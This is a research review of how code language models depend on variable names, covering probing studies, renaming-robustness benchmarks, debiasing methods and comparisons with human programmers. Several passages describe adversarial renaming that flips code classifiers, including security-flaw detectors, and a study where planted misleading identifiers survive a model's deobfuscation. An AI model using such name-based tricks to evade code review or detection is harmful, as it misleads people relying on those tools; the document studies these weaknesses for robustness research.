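Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that let software assign roles to variables, and applied them to 126,926 files in five languages. In a check of 660 selected variables, a human annotator agreed with 86% of the roles the software assigned, but the software found only 68% of the roles the annotator identified.

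The main test used 4,238 pairs of variables from code in C, C++, JavaScript and Python. In each pair, one variable had a given role and the other did not, but both came from the same language and had similar surface features, such as name length and the number of loops nearby. Linear probes were then trained on the representations of five generative models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

The probe's results depend heavily on which position it reads. In `total += n`, the vector at `total` contains no information about the `+= n` that follows, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The study therefore added another mention of the variable, such as `print(total)`, after the statement and read the vector at that mention.

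The probes' AUROC on the matched pairs was 0.906 to 0.913, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen variable with the role gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Vasson and colleagues then gave neutral names to both variables in 100 pairs per role, without changing the probes. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. A classifier given only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing, and one given only the text of the code up to the same point fell from 0.740 to 0.723. The probes therefore use information that neither the name nor simple text patterns provide. But other names and the comments were left in place, so the test covers only the spelling of one variable.

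### Do the probes detect the role itself?

A good probe for gatherers should also detect when a variable is no longer a gatherer. Changing `total += result` to `total = result` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder, while the loop, starting value and name stay the same. Vasson and colleagues tested the probes on 1,698 such edits, which language models had reviewed to confirm that the variable no longer had its original role.

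The probes scored the original program higher than the edited one in 81% to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the classifier that used only the code's text. But when the probes' output was limited to yes or no, they still classified the role as present in 68% to 71% of the edited programs.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a probe classifies any score above 0.5 as positive, and gives the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.7. It ranks the two correctly but misclassifies the edited version. Vasson and colleagues had set the cut-offs beforehand, using pairs of variables from different programs. An edited program keeps almost all the code that typically surrounds a gatherer, which seems to be enough for a high score. An AUROC of 0.91 therefore overstates how well the probes recognise the role itself. The small loss after renaming calls for the same caution, because a probe can do without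 the name and still rely on the surrounding code.

### Why readable information may go unused

Even a perfect probe would show only that a representation contains information, not that the model uses it. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *b* is 1 for gatherers and 0 for everything else. A probe that reads *b* is always right, but if the later layers use only *a*, changing *b* has no effect on the model's output. In a real network, later layers can likewise have matrices that map the probe's direction to zero. Renaming variables can therefore change the model's answer without changing the probe's result, or the reverse.

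Vasson and colleagues tested whether three Gemma models use what they record about variables' roles when writing solutions to short Python problems. As the models wrote, the researchers altered features associated with those roles. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing a feature often made the role disappear from the solution, but it usually broke the program as well.

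| Model | Cases in which the role disappeared | Of these, solutions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 |

Changes that left a working program were not clearly more common than with random features. A separate experiment added role directions, including those from the probes, and considered only strengths that did not reduce the number of correct programs in a tuning set. The best strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

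This is only weak evidence that the models ignore roles. A single feature carries less information about a role than the whole vector does, and removing it may damage unrelated computations. The smaller models also programmed poorly even without any intervention. Gemma 3 4B solved only 14 of the 121 problems, so there were few correct solutions in which to observe a role change.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe recovered the complete list only 8.9% of the time, even though the network answered almost every question correctly. Patching had already shown that the values were spread over the right-hand sides of the assignments, with no single vector holding the whole list.

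## How often does renaming change a model's answer?

To test how much a model depends on names, researchers give it a program and a consistently renamed copy, then compare the two answers. Some report the share of answers that changed, and others report the drop in accuracy. On the same data, the share of changed answers can be more than twenty times the drop in accuracy.

### Changed answers and lost accuracy

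Suppose that after renaming, a right answer becomes wrong on a share *a* of the programs, a wrong answer becomes right on a share *b*, and one wrong answer replaces another on a share *c*. Then

share of answers that change = *a* + *b* + *c*

fall in accuracy = *a* − *b*

Renaming can change many of a model's answers without lowering its accuracy, either because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones or because most changes are from one wrong answer to another. Renaming invariance concerns the share of answers that change, so someone who wants to know how much worse a model does on badly named code needs the fall in accuracy instead.

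Accuracy alone still limits how many answers can have changed. The share of changed answers is at least as large as the rise or fall in accuracy. It also has an upper limit, because a model that scores *p*% before renaming and *q*% after must be right both times on at least *p* + *q* − 100% of the programs. If a model goes from 99% to 98%, between 1% and 3% of its answers changed. If it goes from 40% to 38%, the share could be anything from 2% to 100%.

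A generative model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can give two different answers to the same program. This inflates the share of answers that change after renaming, but not the average fall in accuracy, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel out. Researchers would also have to run the model on the original program more than once to know how many answers changed because of the new name.

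### Early tests on smaller models

In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) reported both measures for three neural networks, none of them a transformer, that guess a Java method's name from its body. Their software renamed one variable at a time to a neutral name, producing 1.8 million renamed methods. In one method, renaming `other` to `var0` changed the guess from the correct `compareTo` to `getCount`. Overall, renaming changed 45% of code2vec's guesses, 48% of code2seq's and 33% of those made by GGNN, a network that also uses data flow.

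On the largest of three datasets, code2vec changed 42.1% of its guesses, but most of these changes made no difference to its accuracy. It replaced one wrong name with another in 37.4% of all cases, a right name with a wrong one in 3.3%, and a wrong name with the right one in 1.4%. Its accuracy on whole names fell by only 1.9 points, from 18.7% to 16.8%.

In *Which Features Are Learned by CodeBERT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) replaced different kinds of names in code and retrained CodeBERT-style models on it. In Java code search, where a model matches methods to English descriptions, accuracy was 70.4% with the original names, 67.7% with random variable names, 60.9% with random method names, and 17.4% with all names random. Misleading names did slightly more harm than random ones on average. Replacing all the names lowered accuracy by about four times the sum of the separate losses,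 so the names that remained must have made up for the missing ones. Because the models were retrained, these figures show how much useful information names contain, not how a finished model reacts to renaming.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested the worst case, using software to search for plausible new names that would make a classifier change a correct answer. With CodeBERT, the search succeeded for 54% of functions in a test of detecting security flaws, 28% of pairs in clone detection and 36% of programs in a test of identifying the author. With GraphCodeBERT, the rates were 77%, 8% and 61%. These rates show how often at least one harmful choice exists among many candidates, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary renaming. The flaw detectors were right only 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so many of their correct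 answers were probably close calls.

*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, a later benchmark by Wen, Hu and colleagues, compared several ways of searching for new variable names on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The searches overturned 38% to 49% of correct answers on average. Random strings overturned 26% on average, but the rate varied widely by task. For CodeT5, it was 2% in clone detection and 61% in recognising which problem a program solves. Similar tests followed for models that write code. Vasson and colleagues list one from 2023, ReCode, in which the generated code also got worse when identifiers in the prompt changed.

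### Common names in the wrong place

More recent studies mostly use output prediction. A standard benchmark for this task is CRUXEval, which contains 800 short Python functions written by a language model. Each function is named `f` and comes with an input and the correct output.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, renamed all the identifiers in these functions. They drew the new names from 50 popular Python projects, with frequent names more likely to be chosen. The names were therefore familiar but out of place, unlike random strings such as `eAJMfVcq` or names picked to mislead. The researchers ran the renamed functions to check that the outputs had not changed, then tested 14 models.

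GPT-5.2, OpenAI's main model of December 2025, fell from 99.24% to 75.75%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous month, fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano fell from 97.20% to 93.88%. The other eleven models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, lost 1.1 to 6.5 points.

The average fall was 4.3 points, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2, which accounts for more than a third of the models' combined fall. Spiess and colleagues also found that losses outnumbered gains by more than chance would readily explain in six of the 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 3 Pro was not one of the six, and its fall amounts to about seven programs.

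For the two strongest models, the accuracies also show roughly how many answers changed. Gemini 3 Pro must have changed between 0.9% and 2.4% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 between 23.5% and 25.0%. The small models' accuracies don't allow such an estimate. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 37.88% to 34.63%, but almost any number of its wrong answers could have changed to other wrong answers.

Training a small model to reason did not clearly make it less sensitive to names. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was much better at the task, but renaming lowered its accuracy from 66.13% to 61.25%, a slightly larger drop than the ordinary version's. Qwen2.5 14B had the largest drop among the small models, from 22.50% to 16.00%. It lost more than a quarter of its correct answers, a larger proportion than GPT-5.2 lost.

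### Did the names cause GPT-5.2's fall?

Spiess and colleagues also tested changes other than renaming. In one test they rewrote the syntax, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops. In another they kept the program the same and gave it new inputs. They also reworded the prompt, telling the model to track the type and value of every variable and to consider that the program might stop with an error. The table gives the accuracy of the three strongest models in each test.

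| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.24% | 97.20% | 99.24% |
| Names | 75.75% | 93.88% | 98.37% |
| Syntax | 76.40% | 87.92% | 95.79% |
| Inputs | 79.61% | 96.61% | 99.36% |
| Prompt | 76.17% | 97.08% | 99.42% |
| Prompt and inputs | 75.98% | 96.87% | 99.33% |

The last three rows cover the 684 programs for which there were enough new inputs. On those programs, GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% when nothing changed.

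GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% in every test except the first. Rewording the prompt lowered its score about as much as renaming every identifier did, even though the programs kept their original names. So names may not explain the drop. It seems more likely that something about the first test raised the model's score, and any change removed that advantage.

Memorisation is one possible explanation. CRUXEval is public, and a model that had trained on its questions and answers could do very well on them while being right only about 76% of the time on anything new. The result for new inputs fits this explanation, because those answers were not in the benchmark. The result for the reworded prompt fits less well, because the program and input were unchanged. A model that had memorised the answer should still have given it, unless its recall depended on the usual wording of the prompt.

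The runs may also have differed in ways unrelated to the programs. Spiess and colleagues used the companies' default settings, which can affect how long a model reasons before answering, and they note that a model behind an online service may change over time. They also found that the reworded prompt made GPT-5.2 predict errors that never happen, but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, and they could not explain the rest.

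A direct check would be to run the renamed programs under the reworded prompt. If GPT-5.2 still scored about 76%, the new names would not be lowering its score. There is some reason to expect this, since new inputs lowered its score by almost 20 points under the original prompt but by only 0.2 points under the reworded one.

GPT-5 Nano's scores with the new inputs and the reworded prompt were close to the original, but renaming lowered its score by 3.3 points, so the argument against names as the cause doesn't apply to this model. The effect is small, but it is better evidence about names than GPT-5.2's much larger drop.

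### When the function's name describes the answer

Neutral names lower models' accuracy on CRUXEval about as much as common names do. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 predicted outputs after all functions, parameters and variables were given names such as `f_1` and `Var_1`. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average.

The same change lowered scores by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programs that people wrote for the coding site LeetCode. The table shows results for some of the models.

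| Model | CRUXEval, original | Change after renaming | LiveCodeBench, original | Change after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.5% | −1.7 | 73.8% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | −2.7 | 67.8% | −16.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | −2.3 | 66.0% | −18.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | −2.7 | 64.5% | −9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.5% | −5.4 | 50.7% | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | +0.1 | 34.7% | −4.3 |

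Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to function names. Every function in CRUXEval is already named `f`, so renaming removes only the names inside it. In LiveCodeBench, a name such as `minimumPossibleSum` describes what the function returns. A model can use that description to work out the answer without following each line, or perhaps to recall a known solution. Le and colleagues tested the second possibility by obfuscating names.

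This explanation is plausible, and it fits the large losses of the models that did best on LiveCodeBench. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways. The LiveCodeBench programs are more complex, and people chose their variable names as well as their function names, so the variable names may also be more informative. Three Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost less on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, which function names alone would not explain. Renaming only the functions would test the explanation more directly. The LiveCodeBench results also rest on only 85 solutions, which supply all 479 questions.

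Across both benchmarks, renaming lowered the models' scores by 4.6 points on average, less than inserting irrelevant code (6.5 points) or adding comments that contradicted the program (13.5 points). Rewriting the conditions of `if` and `while` statements in a roundabout form lowered scores by only 1.6 points.

All these results come from models that had to answer at once, in at most 200 tokens. Lam and colleagues also let the models reason step by step, but in this setting they tested renaming only in combination with irrelevant code and rewritten conditions. With all these changes, the 17 models gave 24.6% fewer correct answers when they answered at once, and 14.6% fewer when they reasoned first.

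The combined changes lowered accuracy by at most 1.75 points for three models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which all scored above 93% on the original programs. Renaming alone probably lowers their accuracy even less, unless the changes partly offset one another. The models did need longer reasoning for the altered programs. On LiveCodeBench questions, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew from an average of 906 tokens to 1,618.

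That makes sense for output prediction, because a model that writes down each variable's value as it goes through the program has less need to guess what the function is for. Tracking `maximum` through the misleading version of `f` gives the values 0, 4 and 14, which provide no reason to answer 10.

### When renaming appears to help

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska replaced names with random strings in programs from the same two benchmarks, usually making no more than one such change per copy of a program. Surprisingly, accuracy went up for eight of their nine models.

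The table shows six of the models. Its last two columns show gains, the programs a model solved only after renaming, and losses, those it solved only before. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report the gains, and the losses are calculated from the gains and the accuracies before and after renaming.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, before and after | CRUXEval, before and after | Gained on CRUXEval | Lost on CRUXEval |
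|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1%, 98.5% | 86.0%, 87.0% | 3.6% | about 3% |
| Gemini-3 | 100.0%, 68.1% | 76.8%, 66.2% | 14.4% | about 25% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5%, 54.7% | 48.9%, 49.9% | 5.0% | about 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6%, 76.6% | 59.6%, 64.9% | 10.2% | about 5% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0%, 62.4% | 50.6%, 55.8% | 11.1% | about 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6%, 46.8% | 26.5%, 37.5% | 16.0% | about 5% |

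After renaming, Qwen3-Coder's accuracy on CRUXEval rose by only one point, but its answers for about 9% of the programs changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. For Gemini-3, this share was about 39%, nearly four times its fall in accuracy.

Models may have scored higher on programs with random strings for names because of how the programs were counted, not because the strings made them easier to follow. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two renamed versions of each program, and they report the share of distinct programs with a correct prediction. If solving either version was enough, a model had two chances at a renamed program but only one at the original. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a difficult program correctly on each attempt, whatever the names. Its chance of solving at least one of two renamed versions is then 75%, compared with 50% for the original.

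This would explain why models with middling scores gained the most and GPT-5.2 gained very little, since a model that is nearly always right has few errors for another attempt to correct. It would also mean that the table understates the losses, because a program counts as lost only if the model failed on every renamed version.

Most of the models were also told when an answer was wrong and could try again, for up to five rounds on each version. If a name misled one of these models on the first attempt but not the second, the mistake would therefore not lower its accuracy.

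Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy across LiveCodeBench rose by 14 points with random variable names, but the model did worse with them on one of the paper's examples. It first gave the wrong output for a short function that builds a set called `arr`, and corrected itself after one round of feedback. When the set was called `eAJMfVcq`, the model was still wrong after five rounds.

The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, performance drops of up to 70%. That figure covers five kinds of rewriting, and the largest drops come from loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two passes through a loop out of the loop. Gemini-3's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 100% to 29.6% when Orvalho and Kwiatkowska unrolled loops this way.

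Scores after loop unrolling may be low because many programs had no suitable loop and were counted as failures. Every model, weak or strong, kept between about a quarter and a third of its original score on both benchmarks, as would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop. Renaming doesn't have this problem, since nearly every program has a variable to rename, and GPT-5.2 solved 98.5% of the LiveCodeBench programs after renaming.

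### Why the results for Gemini disagree

Spiess and colleagues found that renaming had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro but lowered GPT-5.2's score by 23 points. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found nearly the opposite. In their tests on the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 gained a point, while Gemini-3, which they date to the November 2025 launch, lost more than ten. Gemini-3 also lost 32 points on LiveCodeBench.

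The kind of name also differs, but this seems unlikely to explain the results. The two models would need severe and opposite weaknesses, with Gemini struggling with the many tokens of a random string and GPT-5.2 with the wrong meaning that a common name can suggest. A single odd string in an otherwise normal program should also be easier to handle than the replacement of every identifier, which is what Spiess and colleagues tested.

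The two studies' results also differ on the original programs, which points to a different cause. On CRUXEval with nothing renamed, Gemini scored 99.2% in one study and 76.8% in the other, and GPT-5.2 scored 99.2% and 86.0%. Gemini's 22-point gap is twice as large as the effect of renaming that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska measured on that benchmark, so something about how the studies ran the models mattered more than the names did.

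The two studies used different prompts. Spiess and colleagues showed the models two solved examples and asked for the answer with no extra information. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska gave one example and asked for an explanation of up to 1,000 tokens. They also set a five-minute limit, so a model that reasoned for too long could fail a program it was able to solve. The greater number of attempts in their study should have raised the scores, so the lower results on the original programs are harder to attribute to a lack of ability.

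Training on the benchmarks could also make a model more sensitive to renaming. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 may have trained on LiveCodeBench, which appeared in 2024, well before either model. A model that had memorised the programs might fail to recognise them under new names. This could explain why Gemini-3's score fell from perfect, but GPT-5.2 had almost the same opportunity to memorise LiveCodeBench and its score did not fall.

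For CRUXEval, there is better evidence that Gemini can do the task without memorised answers. In Spiess and colleagues' test with new inputs, Gemini 3 Pro was right 99.4% of the time and made no mistakes on 97% of the programs. A model this reliable, which also keeps 98% accuracy when all the identifiers change, is unlikely to start failing on a quarter of the programs because of one random string. The large falls in accuracy reported for Gemini-3 are more likely to come from the prompt, the time limit or some other feature of the runs. The same is true of GPT-5.2's fall in the other study.

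Renaming has a modest effect on most models that answer immediately. On CRUXEval, the effect is typically two or three points for both common and neutral names, and it is larger where a function's name describes its result. For the strongest models of late 2025, the best-supported estimates are a loss of about one point for Gemini 3 Pro and about three for GPT-5 Nano. There is no reliable estimate for GPT-5.2.

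### Do the wrong answers follow the names?

A new name can lead to a wrong answer by making the program look unfamiliar, which causes more mistakes of every kind, or by having a meaning that suggests a particular answer. With the misleading version of `f`, a model that answers 10 has probably followed the name `maximum`, while one that answers 17 has made a mistake that the name doesn't explain.

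Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested this distinction on other tasks, such as writing a one-sentence summary of a function. They renamed each program in three ways, using names similar to the originals, neutral names, and names taken from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as names became less informative and then misleading. With the unrelated names, the answers often moved towards the meaning of the program that the names came from. If those names merely made the code look odd, the answers should have got worse in no particular direction.

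The study appeared in September 2026, but its larger models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) are much older. None of the renaming tests described here includes a model released since mid-2026. The results for reasoning models suggest that newer systems should do better at output prediction, but they are weak evidence about summaries, where a model has no calculation to check its answer against.

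Shen and colleagues also had the models infer a variable's type, using only examples where the nearby code settled the answer. Renaming the variable had less effect on this task. The models relied less on names when they could find the answer in the nearby code.

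## When should a model use variable names?

Programmers choose variable names to tell other people what code is for, so a name is evidence about the program. A model that changes its answer when someone renames the variable `total` to `maximum` may therefore not be making a mistake.

Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* that human readers also guess what code means from names and familiar patterns, because working through every statement takes so much effort. For example, they can assume that a function called `quicksort` sorts. Programmers also help their readers by sticking to familiar forms. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* that most people strongly prefer `i = i+1` to `i = 1+i`, although the computer treats them alike.

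Bad names slow people down. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve* (2018), 88 Java developers found a mistake in a program's logic about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from popular Java libraries, some with the original names and some with single letters. For three of the methods, the original names gave no significant advantage, which Avidan and Feitelson attribute to those names being poor or even misleading.

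A model that is bad at tracing code can do better by following variable names, even when the code alone determines the answer. Suppose a model traces programs correctly 80% of the time, following the names gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. (These numbers are invented.) The trace is right and the name wrong in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of programs, while the name is right and the trace wrong in 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. So when exactly one is right, the name is right 83% of the time. For a model that traces correctly 99% of the time, the figures are about 5% and 1%, so it should trust the trace.

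This is a good defence of guessing, but it depends on names usually describing the code accurately. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues recommend using names to guide program analysis only in a "non-adversarial setting". Someone writing malicious code can choose names that make it look harmless.

### Does the right answer change?

Variable names don't affect the output of `f` or the errors it raises. Given a list of strings such as `["3", "4"]`, it stops with a type error under all four names. Likewise, a function that pastes a visitor's text into a database command is open to attack whatever its variables are called.

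Whether a model should use variable names for a task depends on whether renaming variables changes the correct answer, apart from any variable names it contains. Let *A*(*x*) be the correct answer for program *x*. If *A*(*r*(*x*)) = *r*(*A*(*x*)) for every program *x* and every consistent renaming *r*, a model without renaming invariance must be wrong about at least one version of some program. If the equation fails for some program and renaming, a model with renaming invariance must be wrong about at least one program.

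| Task | Correct answer with `total` | Correct answer with `maximum` |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for `[3, 4, 7, 10]` | 14 | 14 |
| Describe what `f` does | Adds up the even numbers | Adds up the even numbers |
| Suggest a name for `f` | `sum_even` | `sum_even` |
| Report possible bugs | None | The name and the code disagree |

The losses in output prediction after renaming are therefore real errors, however natural the guesses behind them.

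Summaries are harder to judge because renaming can hide what a program is for, as when `hours` and `wages` become `var1` and `var2`. Le, Pham and colleagues report that summaries get worse without informative names, but part of that loss is information the program no longer contains. A model that says the `maximum` version finds the largest number is wrong, though, because the code shows that it doesn't.

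Suggesting a name for a function raises the same difficulty, and the usual scoring makes it worse. Benchmarks compare the model's suggestion with the programmer's original name for the function, even after the variables are renamed. A model can lose points for omitting wages from the name even if nothing in the renamed code refers to them.

Whether a bug finder should use names depends on the kind of bug. Crashes and security flaws don't depend on names, so a detector whose output changes after a consistent renaming is wrong at least once. Other bugs consist of code that does something its author didn't intend, and names are among the best evidence of intent. Casalnuovo and colleagues argue that a mismatch between names and behaviour is a strong sign of confusing or defective code. In the `maximum` version of `f`, the programmer may have wanted the largest even number and written `+=` by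 mistake, but a tool that ignored names would have no reason to flag it.

### Subtracting what the names suggest

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the helpful effects of names from the misleading ones. In their main example, a transformer called NCS correctly named a sorting function `sort`. When they renamed the function's array from `arr` to `f`, NCS predicted `open`, possibly because `f` often stands for a file in functions with that name. Replacing every name with a placeholder such as `VAR_0` would prevent this, but it lowered the F1 score for naming functions by 13% in Java and 30% in Python.

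Their method asks a counterfactual question: what would the model answer if it saw only the names? It then subtracts part of that answer from the full one. The same network scores the possible answers from three inputs:

- *Z*f, from the code without its identifiers
- *Z*k, from the whole program
- *Z*t, from the identifiers alone

Training teaches the network to answer correctly from the average of the three scores, and also from *Z*f and *Z*t separately. When the model makes a prediction, the method takes that average and subtracts α times the score that the names would produce if the other two inputs were empty:

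(*Z*f + *Z*k + *Z*t)/3 − α(*u* + *u* + *Z*t)/3

Here *u* is the score for an empty input. It is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does dividing by 3. The model therefore picks the answer with the highest value of

*Z*f + *Z*k + (1 − α)*Z*t

Suppose the three scores are 2, 2 and 0 for `sort`, and 1, 2.5 and 2 for `open`. With α = 0, `open` wins by 5.5 to 4. With α = 0.8, the names count only a fifth as much, and `sort` wins by 4 to 3.9.

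Gao and colleagues tested the method by replacing the identifiers in test programs with others chosen at random from the same dataset. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for naming functions, averaged over six programming languages, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Model and task | Original names | With the method | Random names | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCS, naming functions | 28.5 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 16.9 |
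| CodeBERT, naming functions | 40.8 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| CodeBERT, detecting flaws | 63.5% | 64.1% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
| CodeBERT, recognising the problem a program solves | 98.0% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 97.6% |

The method recovered about three quarters of the performance CodeBERT lost in detecting flaws, but only about a third of what it lost in naming functions. It also made CodeBERT harder to attack. In flaw detection, a search for harmful new names succeeded on 25% of the programs, down from 54%.

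Most of the improvement came from the training, and the rest from the subtraction. For PHP functions with random names, CodeBERT's naming score rose from 23.4 to 31.3 after the new training with α set to zero, and to 35.8 with the subtraction. In flaw detection, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 61.3% and then to 62.0%. Practice at answering without names may explain much of the gain, whether or not the causal reasoning is sound. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with simpler ways of combining several predictions.

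The best α depended on whether the names were trustworthy. With the original names, results peaked at around 0.6, so the names alone still provided some useful evidence. With random names, results kept improving up to 1. The method has no way to detect whether names are trustworthy, so someone has to choose α in advance. It also needs labelled examples for each task, which suited the small fine-tuned models of 2022 better than it suits today's general-purpose ones.

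### People and models on the same programs

If people make the same mistakes as models, relying on names may just be part of reading code. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science students questions about what 20 short functions would output, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Each student answered 12 questions using only pencil and paper. Some functions kept their original variable names, and some had uninformative or misleading ones. In others, software had scrambled the control flow by rearranging the order of the code and hiding simple operations behind extra function calls.

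Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, 2026) then tested seven small language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same functions. The table shows accuracy for the students and the three most accurate models. The first two models are trained to reason before answering.

| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Scrambled control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
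| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% |

Uninformative names did little harm to the students or the two reasoning models. Misleading names lowered those models' scores by 11 to 12 points but the students' by only about 2. The students had more trouble with scrambled control flow than with misleading names, but the reverse was true of all three models. Function names may account for some of the harm to the models, because only the misleading versions gave the function a meaningful name. The other versions called it something like `myFunct`.

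The students' average hides a large difference between the languages. With uninformative names, their accuracy fell from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 53% in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty assumptions. But each figure is based on only 47 to 67 answers, and chance could explain the rise in Python.

The harm from bad names is clearer in the students' response times. Students took about 140 seconds per question with the original code and roughly a minute longer with any of the altered versions. When the names were misleading, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, which suggests that students who checked the code could avoid being misled. The length of the models' reasoning changed much less. On a separate set of 50 problems, the reasoning behind correct answers averaged 911 tokens with the original names,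 925 with uninformative names and 962 with misleading ones.

The students and the reasoning models tended to do worse on the same questions. The correlation between their accuracies was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four reasoning models (1 would be perfect agreement) and close to zero for the other three models. But this is weak evidence about the effect of names, because some functions are harder than others and both groups did better in Python. The highest correlation also came from a model that answered at most 6% of the questions correctly.

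Le, Nguyen and Nguyen emphasise that the most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones (56% against 40%), while no model showed a similar gain. Those percentages correspond to about 15 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, which is too few to show that experience protects people from bad names.

Even if models closely matched people, the models' wrong answers would still be wrong, though the match would help explain the errors and perhaps predict them.

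### Wrong names in restored code

A model can also work out what a variable does and still give it the wrong name. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) studied this in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* by asking Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to restore two obfuscated JavaScript programs to readable form. One simulated a network of points that push each other apart, and the other found the shortest path across a grid. Before obfuscating the first program, Guzmán Lorenzo changed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`. The obfuscator then hid these names in an encoded list, from which the model could recover them.

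The wrong names appeared in the restored code in all eight ordinary runs with the first program and all five with the second. Yet in 15 of 17 runs with the first program, the model also described the operation correctly, for example in a comment about the strength of repulsion beside a variable called `attraction`. Guzmán Lorenzo scored these descriptions without a second rater and knew which names were wrong.

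Whether this is an error depends on what "restore" means. If the aim is to recover the original source, the decoded names are the best available answer, and the correct output changes when they do. Guzmán Lorenzo accepts that this reading is possible. But it can't explain why the wrong names remained in all nine runs where the prompt told the model to verify the names, in some cases by checking each one against the mathematics or by treating the list as possibly adversarial.

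Changing the task reduced wrong names more than asking the model for checks did. When Guzmán Lorenzo told the model to write a fresh implementation, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. In the pathfinding program, the wrong names disappeared. So the model could choose suitable names, but when asked to restore the code, it usually kept the ones it had decoded.

The model could keep a wrong name even when it was implausible. It left `combustion` in place of `repulsion` in all five runs where every replacement name was unrelated to the program. But when all the replacements came from engineering, the model corrected them every time. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that it may recognise a consistent set of terms from the wrong field more easily than a single wrong name.

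The study covers two programs, and 183 of its 192 main runs used Opus 4.6. The other nine used a smaller Claude model. The study is good evidence that a capable model can describe code correctly and misname it in the same answer, but it is not good evidence that other models do this.

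## How much does duplicated code inflate test scores?

Researchers usually collect programs from GitHub and split them at random into a training set and a test set. Because so many files on GitHub are copies, a random split nearly always puts some of the same code in both sets.

### Copies on GitHub

Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, looked for copies among 428 million files of Java, C++, Python and JavaScript from 4.5 million GitHub projects. They left out forks, which are copies of whole projects that GitHub itself records as copies. Only about 85 million of the files were distinct, so 80% were redundant copies. (The figure of 70% that Hernández López and colleagues cite comes from the paper's summary but doesn't match its counts.)

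| Language | Files | Distinct text | Distinct tokens | No near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C++ | 61.6 million | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 6% | 5% | 3% |

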